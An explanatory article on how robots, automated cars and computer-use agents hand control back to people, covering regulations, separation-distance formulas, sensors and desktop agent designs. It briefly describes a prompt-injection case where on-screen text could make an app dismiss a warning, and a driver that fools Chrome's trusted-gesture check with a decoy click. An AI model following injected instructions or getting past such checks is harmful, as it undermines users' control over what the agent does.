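# How machines yield control to people in shared workspaces: robots, automated cars and computer-use agents

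## What yielding control involves

A machine yields control when it stops acting on controls or objects that it shares with a person, so that the person can act on them. Engineers have long worked on this problem for industrial robots and automated cars, and it has come up again with AI agents that operate ordinary desktop software. It arises when a worker reaches into a robot's cell, the guarded area in which the arm moves, to free a jammed part. It also arises when a driver grabs the wheel of a car that is steering itself along a motorway, or when a user sees an AI agent entering the wrong address in an online form and moves the mouse to correct it.

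A robot arm, an automated car and a computer-use agent are all in the middle of a task when they yield control. The arm has momentum and may be holding a part, the car has traffic beside it, and the agent may already have its next two clicks queued. Yielding therefore takes time, and what the machine does in that time determines whether the person gets usable control or just a machine that has stopped.

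### The steps of a transfer

Any such transfer consists of the same six steps. A log can record when each step starts and ends, so someone can measure how long it takes.

| Step | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the person | the person enters the space or touches a control | a sensor or program registers it |
| Decide whether to yield | the sensor or program has registered the person | the software has settled on yielding or carrying on |
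| Reach a safe point | the software has settled on yielding | the current action has ended, or has paused where it can do no harm |
| Release the controls | the action has reached its safe point | the person's inputs alone take effect |
| Signal the change | control changes hands | the person has noticed |
| Resume | the person lets go or gives permission | the machine acts again |

At the robot cell, the early intervals of detection, decision and braking must together take less time than the worker's hand needs to reach the robot arm. Robot cells therefore rely on a protective stop, a controlled stop that a safety function triggers without waiting for the task program.

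The point at which a machine can safely yield control varies a great deal. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and left open whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step, and how it should undo what it has just done. A half-finished file move might do damage, unlike a half-typed address. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's help, lets the automation stay on during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of collision has gone, even if the driver is trying to switch it off.

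A machine can release control all at once or gradually. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) compared the two approaches for steering. In the baseline, drivers got full control as soon as they intervened. In the gradual version, the car capped the driver's share of control at 30%, then 60%, then 90 or 100%, depending on how well the driver was coping. The takeover counted as complete only once the driver's actual share had stayed in the top band for 1.5 seconds. Release times measured to this endpoint are not directly comparable with times measured to the driver's first touch.

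Signalling a change of control matters because a person who does not know about it may steer against the machine or wait for it to act. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for supervising drone fleets, ranks control transitions among the most demanding moments of such work. Supervisors who have been only partly involved may intervene too late, or the system may behave unexpectedly.

The conditions for a machine to resume control can depend on how the person took over. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers cars that steer and keep their speed while the driver watches. If the driver brakes harder than the system, it must not resume speed control until the driver takes a separate action, but it resumes by itself after the driver overrides it with the accelerator. A plausible reason is that a push on the accelerator is usually temporary, whereas braking may mean that the driver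 has seen something the car has not.

### Driving automation levels

How much a driver knows about the road when grabbing the wheel depends on the level of automation. The engineering standard SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5, and the boundary that matters for yielding control is between levels 2 and 3.

At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises constantly and remains responsible. UNECE's Regulation No. 171, which covers level 2 systems, requires a car travelling above 10 km/h to warn a driver who has looked away from the road for five seconds. In principle the driver is always ready, so the car can hand over control immediately.

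At level 3 the driver may look away but must answer a request to drive. UNECE's Regulation No. 157 calls this request a transition demand; researchers usually call it a takeover request. The car keeps driving after issuing it. If the driver does not respond, the car begins its fallback, a minimum risk manoeuvre that brings it to a standstill. The manoeuvre starts no earlier than ten seconds after the request began, though a severe failure can bring it forward. The driver may watch a film on the car's own display, which switches off when the request comes, but may not climb into the back. The car issues a transition demand if the driver's seat is empty for more than one second. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds.

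Newer rules keep the distinction under other names. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations distinguish features that need a "fallback user" to resume control on request from features that don't need one, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by Autocrypt, which sells vehicle security software.

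### The loop of a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It works in a loop. An application captures a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task. The model returns one or more actions, and the application carries them out in order and captures a new screenshot. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the model returns two actions in a single call, clicking a search field and then typing "penguin". Anthropic's *Computer use tool* and Google's documentation describe the same cycle.

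The model receives nothing from the screen between screenshots. If the user moves the mouse while the model is working out its next click, the model cannot detect it, so the application that carries out the actions must. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed an agent called Agent S2 on 37 desktop tasks and found that planning and reflection, both of which require model calls, took 75% to 94% of the total time. A user who reached for the mouse at a random moment would therefore most likely have found the pointer idle. A few seconds later, the model would have returned a click based on a screenshot that was now out of date.

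The problem is worse when an agent sends several actions in one call, because the user may intervene partway through. Anthropic tells developers to run the actions in order and to drop the rest if one fails. It also tells any application that asks for human approval to do so before each action, since a batch can complete a multistep operation in a single turn. An application could likewise drop the remaining actions when the user starts using the mouse.

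Yielding control gets harder when the model writes code. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends letting the model write a script, which can contain loops and conditions as well as clicks. The application then receives one request instead of, say, twenty, and there is no natural place to stop unless the script or the environment running it checks for the user. In its sample code, OpenAI asks the model to leave the fail-safe enabled in PyAutoGUI, a library for scripting the mouse and keyboard. The fail-safe aborts the script when the pointer reaches a corner of the screen, which helps only users who know to move the pointer there.

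Some agents avoid using the shared mouse. Cua's *What is computer use* distinguishes background control from foreground control, which takes over the real mouse and keyboard so that the person cannot use the computer in the meantime. OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps*, the guide to a Mac agent as it stood in September 2026, shows how the method of control affects which inputs pause the agent. When the agent used the mouse and keyboard, any input from the user paused it. When it worked through an app's accessibility controls, the pointer stayed free and only input in that app paused it.

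### Override, handover and authority

The worker, the driver and the computer user in the opening cases all start the transfer themselves, which is called an override. In a handover, the machine starts the transfer, as a level 3 car does when it issues a transition demand. This changes the order of the steps because the signal has to come first. The car must also leave a time budget longer than the driver's takeover time, which runs from the request to the first deliberate control input.

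Computer-use agents also hand over control, though developers often use "hand over" for exchanges that leave the agent in control. OpenAI's *Computer use* (June 2026 version) requires the user to take over for the last step of a password change and for getting past a browser's safety warning. To delete data or send a message, the agent needs only the user's confirmation. It then carries out the action itself, so it keeps control throughout.

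A single action can both override the machine and start a handover. Under UNECE's Regulation No. 157, a driver who has hands on the wheel and brakes harder than the car switches the automation off. If the driver's hands are off the wheel, the same braking overrides only the car's control of its speed. The car keeps steering and issues a transition demand, because nobody else is steering.

Control is also different from authority, the right to decide who has control. A driver may be steering while the car has the power to block a particular turn of the wheel. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) studied robots whose level of autonomy could be changed by either the operator or switching software. The design assumed that each side would always accept a switch. The paper calls this a weakness, because an operator might refuse to give up control in the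 middle of a manoeuvre, and the software might insist in a critical situation.

One answer is to rank the two. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) the human ranks higher. While the human has control, it passes to the machine only if both agree. While the machine has control, the outcome depends on $\tilde{P}_{k+1}$, the cost advantage of putting the human in charge, and on $p_k$, the human's propensity to override:

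- If $\tilde{P}_{k+1}$ is below $H_k/p_k$, the machine keeps control.
- If it lies between $H_k/p_k$ and $A_k/(1-p_k)$, the human takes control without needing the machine's agreement.
- Otherwise both agree to hand control to the human.

With $H_k$ and $A_k$ fixed and positive, a higher $p_k$ lowers the first threshold and raises the second, which widens the band in which the human simply takes over. A low $p_k$ is more troubling, because a person's propensity to override is a poor measure of the need to. A distracted person has a low $p_k$, which raises the first threshold, so the machine keeps control even where human control would be considerably better.

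The introduction to UNECE's Regulation No. 157 for automated cars says the driver can override the system "at any time", but a later clause lets the car weaken or suppress a driver's input if it has detected that the input is about to cause a collision. There are good reasons for this, since a driver who wakes suddenly and steers towards a lorry has not made a considered decision. But it also means that in some emergencies the car can overrule the driver based on faulty sensor readings, with no time for the driver to correct it. Any rule that ranks the human above the machine also presupposes that the machine is corrigible, meaning that it accepts a stop or a correction and does not act to prevent or provoke one.

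### Why a stop button is not enough

A stop button ends what the machine is doing without putting anyone else in charge. This is dangerous on a motorway, so UNECE's Regulation No. 157 requires the car to make sure that the driver is in control of the steering when they switch the system off. For instance, the off switch can be on the steering wheel, or the car can confirm that the driver is holding the wheel. The switch must also be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press.

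Stopping a machine does not always give a person control of the task. A robot arm can stop with a part still clamped in its gripper, leaving the worker without the part. On a desktop, the effects of a stop are harder to see. Anthropic's computer-use tool has separate actions for pressing and releasing the mouse button, so a stop between them can leave the button down and turn the user's first movement into a drag. For computer-use agents, Feng and colleagues distinguish interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, which lets the user assume control of the task environment.

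Real products fall at various points between the two. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, a guide to running the Claude model on a Mac from the command line, pressing Esc aborts the current action, brings back the windows that Claude had hidden and returns control to the user. This is most of a transfer, but the session keeps its exclusive lock on computer use until it exits, so a user who wants a second Claude session to finish the job has to close the first. OpenWork also warned that stopping does not undo completed changes, so the person may take over a form with three wrong fields and no list of which ones they are.

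### Missed and false yields

A machine can fail to give way when a person needs control, which is a missed yield, or give way when nobody needs it, which is a false yield. A false yield can happen when a knee knocks the steering wheel or a sleeve brushes the trackpad.

Most designs compare some signal $x$, such as the force on the wheel, with a threshold $\theta$, and yield when $x \geq \theta$. The two error rates are then

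$$M(\theta) = P(x < \theta \mid \text{control needed}), \qquad F(\theta) = P(x \geq \theta \mid \text{control not needed}).$$

Raising $\theta$ can only lower $F$ and raise $M$, and lowering it does the reverse. If some accidental knocks are harder than some deliberate pushes, no setting brings both $F$ and $M$ to zero. Requiring a minimum duration creates a similar trade-off. A wheel that ignores any push shorter than half a second ignores most knocks, but it also responds to every real override half a second later, and yielding too late is as bad as not yielding.

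The two car regulations guard against different errors. For level 2, UNECE's Regulation No. 171 limits missed yields by capping the force needed to override the steering at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. For level 3, UNECE's Regulation No. 157 limits false yields by requiring a threshold of force and duration that prevents unintentional override. A false yield at level 3 is a hazard because it can leave the wheel to someone who is reading, whereas a robot that stops for no reason mostly just reduces production.

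Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Regulation No. 157, for example, requires the steering threshold to vary with signs of the driver's attention, which can distinguish between pushes of equal force. A manufacturer can therefore accept a lighter push from a driver who is watching the road than from one who is asleep.

False yields can also outnumber useful ones when the user rarely needs control. Suppose an application checks 1,000 times in an hour whether the user wants control, the user wants it twice, and the false-yield rate per check is 1%. The user gets about ten needless pauses for two useful ones, and may well look for a way to turn them off. Feng and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in agents that ask for supervision on sensitive pages, where too few triggers miss sensitive information and too many interrupt the work with transfers of control.

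A product can also let the user decide when the agent yields control. By the end of November 2026, OpenWork's guide no longer mentioned pausing on the user's input and described a "Take over" button instead. If the automatic pause has gone, accidentally brushing the trackpad no longer stops the agent, but a user who grabs the mouse without pressing the button will be moving the pointer while the agent is still trying to use it.

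Handovers can also be missed or triggered needlessly, and the user may give no signal that one is needed. Microsoft warns that its computer-use tool relies on a probabilistic model to request human review, so a request may not appear when a person would want a pause, or may appear when no pause is necessary. It tells customers not to rely on these requests as a fail-safe, so users have to override the tool themselves when a needed request doesn't appear.

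## Detecting a person near a robot and stopping in time

Workers often need a robot to stop before they have asked it to. *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a test protocol from the European robot safety project COVR, describes a typical case. A fence encloses the robot on every side but the front, where a laser scanner detects anyone who comes in. A part slips out of the gripper, and the worker reaches in on impulse to pick it up. The worker hasn't pressed a button or touched the arm, so the safety system has to treat the worker's presence as a request to stop, and the arm has to stop before the worker's hand reaches it.

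### Four ways to work beside a robot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 in 2016. It describes four ways for a robot to share a workspace with people:

- In monitored standstill, the robot stops when a person comes in and stays still with its motors powered. A safety function cuts the power if the arm moves.
- In hand guiding, the person leads the arm by a handle or similar device, so a push works as a command.
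- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the two can meet.
- In power and force limiting, the arm may touch the person, but not hard enough to injure.

Speed and separation monitoring suits places where people mostly just walk past the robot. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* explains that a robot that has already slowed can stop sooner if a passer-by comes closer.

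Power and force limiting lets people come closest to the robot, but the robot must move much more slowly. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured the contact forces of a KUKA arm at five speeds and worked out how fast it could move near each part of the body. In their screwdriving task, the arm's full speed was 1,600 mm/s, but the cap was 50 mm/s near the skull, 100 mm/s near the hands and 200 mm/s near the thighs. They used the contact limits for clamping, which are stricter than those for a blow from which the body can recoil.

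ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2011 edition listed the four methods without explaining how to implement them. ISO/TS 15066 provided that explanation but was not binding. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of the specification, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces where each part went. The formula for the safe distance moved into a normative annex, so integrators, the firms that build robot cells, now have to follow it. The contact limits for 29 regions of the body moved into an informative annex, although the main text refers designers to it.

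ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) drops the term "collaborative robot" in its part on complete robot cells, because only a whole application can be verified as collaborative. The same arm may be safe holding a sponge and dangerous holding a blade. This part also lists only three kinds of collaboration, since monitored standstill has moved to the general safety functions. The part on the robot itself adds a class with lighter requirements for arms that weigh at most 10 kg, push with at most 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 mm/s.

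According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. Manufacturers who follow them can now presume that their machines meet the legal safety requirements the standards cover.

### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap that still lets the robot stop before it hits someone. Suppose a person walks straight towards a moving arm. During the reaction time $T_r$, the sensor scans, the controller computes and the brakes engage, while the arm carries on at its full speed $v_r$. The arm then brakes for a stopping time $T_s$, over a stopping distance $S_s$. The person keeps walking at speed $v_h$ throughout. The gap has to cover all of this movement, plus some allowances:

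$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The first term is the distance the person travels while the robot reacts and stops. If the system cannot measure the person's speed, the assumed speed under ISO/TS 15066 is 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s when the person is within half a metre. A worker who lunges for a falling part may well move faster than these values.

The second term is the distance the robot travels while it reacts, and the third is its stopping distance. At constant deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is $v_r^2/2a$, so doubling the speed quadruples it.

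$C$ is the reach allowance, the distance a hand can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it. For a row of light beams, the standard formula is $C = 8(d - 14)$ in millimetres, where $d$ is the width of the smallest object the sensor can reliably detect. The allowance is zero when $d$ is 14 mm and 200 mm when $d$ is 39 mm.

$Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives the robot's error as typically 0.1 mm and treats it as negligible. Bricher and Müller found mean errors of 7 to 11 mm in the tool position their software calculated, even though the arm can return to the same point within 0.1 mm. The difference is small compared with the other terms, but it shows that a robot's repeatability is not a measure of its accuracy.

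The table works through an example with illustrative inputs for a hypothetical robot. The person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop. The reach allowance is 0.20 m, and the two position errors total 0.10 m.

| Term | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.80 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
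| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Reach allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position uncertainty | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.19 m | 1.45 m |

Doubling the reaction time adds 0.26 m because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s for an extra tenth of a second. Braking starts later but takes just as long.

Slowing down early reduces the distance the robot must keep from a person. At 0.5 m/s, with the same deceleration and the original reaction time, the arm stops in 0.15 s over about 0.04 m. The required distance falls from 1.19 m to 0.79 m, so the robot can keep working with the person 40 cm closer.

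The calculation is valid only if the brakes perform as assumed. In *Testing Stopping Performance*, a section of its manual, Universal Robots tells owners to test periodically, because longer stopping times can require changes to the safeguards. If worn brakes took 0.4 s in the example instead of 0.3 s, the person would cover another 0.16 m and the arm another 0.05 m. A safety zone set at 1.19 m would then be 0.21 m too small. Owners can skip the tests if their safeguards rely on the robot's own monitoring of its stopping time or distance. For robots without such monitoring, the 2025 standard requires measurements at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, payload and extension, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

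### NIST's tests of the equation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped draft the part of ISO/TS 15066 on speed and separation monitoring, and built a prototype to test the proposed equation. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, used laser scanners to measure the position and velocity of people in the workspace. The system combined these with the robot's reported position and velocity, calculated the minimum distance, and sent the robot a command to stop or restart. It could not tell people from other moving objects, so it would have treated a passing trolley as a person.

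The tracking also had blind spots where something blocked a scanner's line of sight. In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012) modified the system to monitor this occlusion. The equation cannot correct for occlusion by itself because it requires a measured distance to a person the scanner has detected.

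A pass-or-fail test does not distinguish a stop that comes slightly late from one that comes far too late, which is more serious. *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces* (Marvel, 2013) proposes a graded measure. It encloses the robot and the obstacle in simple bounding shapes and, if the shapes collide, reports the percentage of volume by which one has penetrated the other. It also counts the effect on productivity, so a system cannot score well just by keeping the robot still.

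Marvel and Norcross (2016) followed with *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, which analyzes the equation mathematically, reports test results and gives guidance on the equation's inputs. All this work helped turn a draft formula into something engineers can implement. It is weaker evidence that the formula prevents injuries, partly because NIST was helping to write the specification it was testing.

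### What each sensor misses

A light curtain is a row of parallel beams across an opening, and it stops the robot when something breaks a beam. It can miss objects thinner than its detection limit. It also can't detect a worker who has stepped all the way through into the cell, because the beams are clear again.

A laser scanner sweeps a beam through a flat plane and measures the distance to whatever it hits, so it can keep detecting a person who stands still inside the cell. Mounted horizontally near the floor, it detects legs but can miss an arm reaching over the plane. It also triggers on things other than people. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* notes that other robots and automated vehicles may enter a robot's workspace to deliver parts. A robot that can't tell them from workers slows for them too.

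A depth camera covers a volume, and suitable software can pick out a person's head or hands, but a machine or another person can block the camera's view. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) also had to fill in missing depth readings at edges and on reflective surfaces. In Bricher and Müller's tests, some body postures made detection fail altogether.

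Contact sensing works without a line of sight, but it detects a person only after the robot has touched them. In their force measurements, Bricher and Müller set the arm to stop when the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 newton metres. A contact below the threshold does not stop the arm, and even a modest force can produce a high pressure if the edge is sharp. Designers therefore have to limit the arm's speed and the sharpness of its tools in advance.

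### Stop categories and restarting

Machinery standards sort stops into three categories by what happens to the motors' power. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and mechanical brakes stop the arm. A category 1 stop slows the arm under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also slows the arm under control but leaves the power on, as monitored standstill requires. A category 0 stop is the most abrupt but not always the best, because an arm that suddenly loses power can leave its programmed path.

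The standards distinguish an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a sensor such as a scanner triggers. The 2025 edition also calls for a normal stop, used for instance at the end of a shift, that must not drop the load. IBF Solutions expects the normal stop to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

Safety functions also have a required reliability, on a scale of performance levels from a to e. The default for a protective stop is level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The default for an emergency stop is lower, at level c, probably because the emergency stop is a backup, whereas the protective stop has to work when nobody has noticed the danger.

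A robot may restart by itself only if no one could still be in its work area undetected. Under ISO/TS 15066, a robot that uses speed and separation monitoring may resume automatically once the person has moved far enough away, because the sensors still cover the space between them. In the cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, a scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the protective field, runs at half speed when the person is halfway across the warning field, and returns to full speed when both fields are clear.

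If a worker could be standing behind the light curtain at a cell's entrance, a clear curtain is not enough reason to restart the robot automatically. A restart interlock therefore keeps the robot stopped until someone deliberately resets it, normally from outside the cell and with a full view of it. ISO sets separate requirements for guarding against unexpected restarts and for keeping people from being trapped inside the cell.

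### Learned detection and the cost of needless stops

Safety margins reduce output. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. Researchers have recently tried to recover some of that output by improving detection, prediction or the sizing of safety zones.

Bricher and Müller compared four learned detectors with an industrial laser scanner. A KUKA arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs nearby. The robot slowed to a contact-safe speed whenever the worker came too close, and the researchers timed ten runs with each method. For each detector, they also measured the longest delay from a flash of light until the arm finished slowing down.

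| Method | Longest delay | Person's travel at 1.6 m/s | Mean cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the body | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 25.6 s |
| Positions of the joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 22.8 s |
| Outlines of body parts | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | not given | not given | 27.0 s |
| No detection, always slow | not applicable | not applicable | 35.1 s |

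The slowest detector tied for the shortest cycle time, about 15% below the scanner's. Presumably the worker was usually either at the engine block or well away from it, so the extra distance seldom mattered. In a cell where people are constantly about a metre from the arm, an 812 ms delay would lengthen the cycle much more. The slowest detector was also among the most accurate, with an estimated depth error of about 15 cm, compared with 40 cm for the detector that drew a box around the body.

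The saving is promising for productivity, but it doesn't establish safety. A detector that loses track of the worker can also shorten the cycle, by letting the robot run fast when it should not. The test involved one person and one task. The longest delay was measured over 300 seconds per detector, which is very little evidence for a function that may need to fail less than once in a million hours. Bricher and Müller call the system a feasibility study and say it is not certified or ready to deploy.

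Better prediction could avoid stops even with the same sensors. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) attributes needless stops by standard controllers to the assumption that a person's velocity stays constant. The paper's controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the robot and person will get during a worst-case stop, and adjusts the robot's motion to keep the gap large enough. Two versions were tested on a UR10e arm alongside an industrial monitoring module. On average, the better version strayed 63% less from the planned path than the other. This figure does not show how much output either version gained over the industrial module.

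Bajrami and colleagues left the certified scanner to stop the robot and used a camera only to work out how large the scanner's protective field should be. A large field lets the robot move fast but causes needless stops when people are just passing through. Shrinking the field avoids those stops, but the robot must then move more slowly or brake harder, and braking a heavy arm too hard can overload its drives or disturb the workpiece. In the worked example above, shrinking the field from 1.19 m to 1.00 m with the same brakes would lower the speed limit from 1.0 m/s to about 0.78 m/s.

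To find the best compromise, the researchers recorded how people moved around each cell over several shifts, then replayed the recordings against each permissible field size $j$. They chose the size with the lowest cost:

$$c_s\lambda_j + c_p\left(1 - \frac{v_j}{v_{\text{nom}}}\right)$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the rate of protective stops that the field would have caused, $v_j$ is the highest speed it allows and $v_{\text{nom}}$ is the robot's normal speed. The weights $c_s$ and $c_p$ convert stops and slow running into lost production time. The best field therefore depends on how many people walk past, and it is not always the smallest.

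In working cells at two companies, workers spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture. In one cell, the method cut the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells during the test period, which suggests that the old fields had noticeably reduced output. Two cells are a small sample, though, and confidentiality agreements kept the full data private. Bajrami and colleagues contrast their gain with that of Scalera and colleagues, who resized the zone continuously while the robot moved. Continuous resizing cut task time by up to 26.5% compared with a similar dynamic method, but only under idealised sensing.

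Other firms remained unwilling to try the system despite a 9% gain. Any change to an approved safety design requires a new risk assessment, and only 32% of the surveyed integrators thought reassessing a running cell with data was worthwhile. Bajrami and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the field size during planning, before acceptance testing. Their own method is difficult to use that early because it needs recordings of people moving around a working cell.

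## Detecting the user at a shared desktop and releasing the controls

A robot cell needs scanners to detect a worker, whereas a desktop computer receives every key press and mouse movement from its user. But the agent's clicks can reach the computer by the same route as the user's, which makes them hard to tell apart, and a user who moves the mouse may want to stop the agent or may only want to check an email while it works. Developers have tried four main designs: a stop key that works in every app, a pause whenever the user touches the controls, background input that leaves the user's pointer free, and a separate desktop that the user can enter.

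### Four designs for yielding

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is using a Mac, the user can stop it by pressing Esc anywhere or Ctrl+C in the terminal window. It shows a notification about the Esc key the first time it uses the computer in each turn. The terminal stays visible to the user while Claude works but doesn't appear in the screenshots, so prompts shown there can't feed back into the model.

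Claude Code also consumes the Esc key press, so the app in front never receives it. Anthropic does this to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for the model in on-screen text. Esc normally closes a dialog, so a key press that also reached the app could dismiss a warning that the attacker wanted gone. Consuming the key press also lets a user stop Claude halfway through a form without cancelling the form. The design's weakness is that the user has to know to press Esc. Anthropic lists no way to stop Claude by moving the mouse, so a user who grabs the mouse may have to compete with Claude for the pointer.

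OpenWork's Mac agent used to pause automatically when the user typed or used the mouse. When the agent was working with the mouse and keyboard, it also paused if the user switched to another app, so it did no work while a user spent ten minutes writing an email. According to OpenWork's release notes, since version 0.18.60 the agent has kept working while the user does other things, until the user presses "Take over" or "Stop".

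Background input makes this kind of parallel work possible. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced that the company's Codex agent could operate Mac apps with its own cursor, and that several agents could do so at once without disturbing the user. Anthropic followed later that year, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude's computer use to run in the background on Mac*. Anthropic's guide to its desktop app, *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, describes background work as the default on macOS 15 or later. Claude leaves the pointer and keyboard alone and "generally waits" if the user is typing.

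Claude can still take over the screen if the user chooses the "Full control" setting. Some tasks need the full screen whatever the setting, and Claude asks permission only the first time in a session. A user who agreed at nine o'clock could therefore lose the screen at eleven without being asked again. Codex didn't work in the background on Windows when OpenAI launched it there in May 2026. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use* (2026) quotes a warning that users should expect it to move their pointer.

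The fourth design gives the agent its own desktop. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the agent workspace, a separate Windows session in which the agent runs under its own account while the user keeps working in the normal session. The workspace was still a preview in December 2025, and an administrator had to turn it on. Copilot Actions, the first agent to use it, lets the user take over the task at any time and review what the agent has done, according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025).

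Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a separate machine, a virtual PC in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *W365 for Agents API overview* says that a person can watch a live stream of the agent's screen, send mouse and keyboard input, and take over without disrupting the agent's connection. Keeping the connection makes it easier for the agent to resume later, but the agent can presumably still send clicks in the meantime. A developer who wants the person to have sole control should therefore make sure the agent's actions stop first.

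| Design | Example | What makes the agent yield | Likely missed yield | Likely false yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop key | Claude Code on the command line | Esc or Ctrl+C | The user grabs the mouse but doesn't know the key | The user presses Esc for another reason |
| Pause on input | OpenWork before version 0.18.60, when working with the mouse and keyboard | Any input from the user, or a switch to another app | The software mistakes the user's input for the agent's | The user brushes the trackpad |
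| Background windows | Codex and Claude on recent versions of macOS | A stop command; Claude also generally waits during typing | The user starts editing the agent's document with the mouse | The user types in an unrelated app |
| Separate session or machine | Windows agent workspace, Windows 365 for Agents | The user enters and takes over | The user isn't watching the agent's desktop | Few, since the user's normal input goes elsewhere |

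The last two designs prevent most struggles over the pointer, but they also remove the clearest sign that a user wants control. A user who grabs the mouse when the pointer is shared probably objects to something, but the agent can infer almost nothing from the same movement when the user has a separate pointer. The user then has to notice the agent's mistake and find the button to intervene.

### Telling the user's input from the agent's

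An agent that pauses on input has to ignore the input it creates itself, or it would pause after each of its own clicks. To make this possible, the agent's software can tag every event it sends. Windows flags any event that came from a program rather than a device, and lets the program attach a number to it. On macOS, an event can carry a number chosen by the program that made it, along with that program's process ID.

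Checking for the agent's own tag is safer than checking for the general flag. On-screen keyboards, voice control and remote-access software may also produce flagged events, so an agent that ignored all flagged input could completely ignore a person using them. If it ignores only input with its own tag, it will sometimes pause needlessly, for instance when a text expander fills in an abbreviation, but that is a smaller problem than a user who can't get control.

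A cruder method is to compare the pointer's position with where the agent left it. If the two differ, something else has moved the pointer. This needs no access to the event stream, but it doesn't detect typing, which is often the first thing a user does after spotting a wrong address in a form.

Software can more easily tell a person's input from an agent's when the two use separate channels. If the agent sends its events straight to one app, they don't enter the computer's shared input stream. On a Windows 365 machine, the person's input arrives through the screen-sharing connection and the agent's through another channel, so software can identify whether the person or the agent made each click.

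Identity also matters later, when somebody wants to know whether the user or the agent deleted a file. Microsoft gives each agent an ID distinct from the user's, so that an audit can tell their actions apart. An agent on the user's desktop normally acts through the user's accounts, and OpenAI warns that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as the user's. The agent's log may then be the only record of which actions were the agent's.

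### How background input works

Bonacci (2026), in *Inside macOS window internals*, describes how the software company Cua built an open-source driver that lets agents use Mac apps in the background. It took several attempts:

1. The simplest method is to put a click into the same event stream that the physical mouse uses. macOS then moves the pointer to the position of the click, because that is what happens with a real click.
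2. A program can instead send the click to a single process. The pointer stays where it is, but Chrome silently drops the click because it lacks data that normally accompanies a click from real hardware.
3. A program can bring the app to the front, click, and switch back. This is reliable, but it takes the keyboard focus away from the user and can pull them to another virtual desktop.
4. Cua's driver makes the app active internally without raising its window, then sends the click through SkyLight, an undocumented part of macOS. Chrome accepts clicks that arrive this way, though Bonacci doesn't know exactly why.

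Even then, Chrome blocked some actions, such as playing a video, unless the user had recently made a trusted gesture. Cua's driver therefore sends a decoy click to a point just off the screen before the real one. Keyboard input was much easier because macOS delivers keystrokes addressed to one process only to that process.

An app can't reliably distinguish a person's click from an agent's. Chrome tries to, but the driver bypasses its check. To determine who is in control, a website or app would need the agent's software to identify itself.

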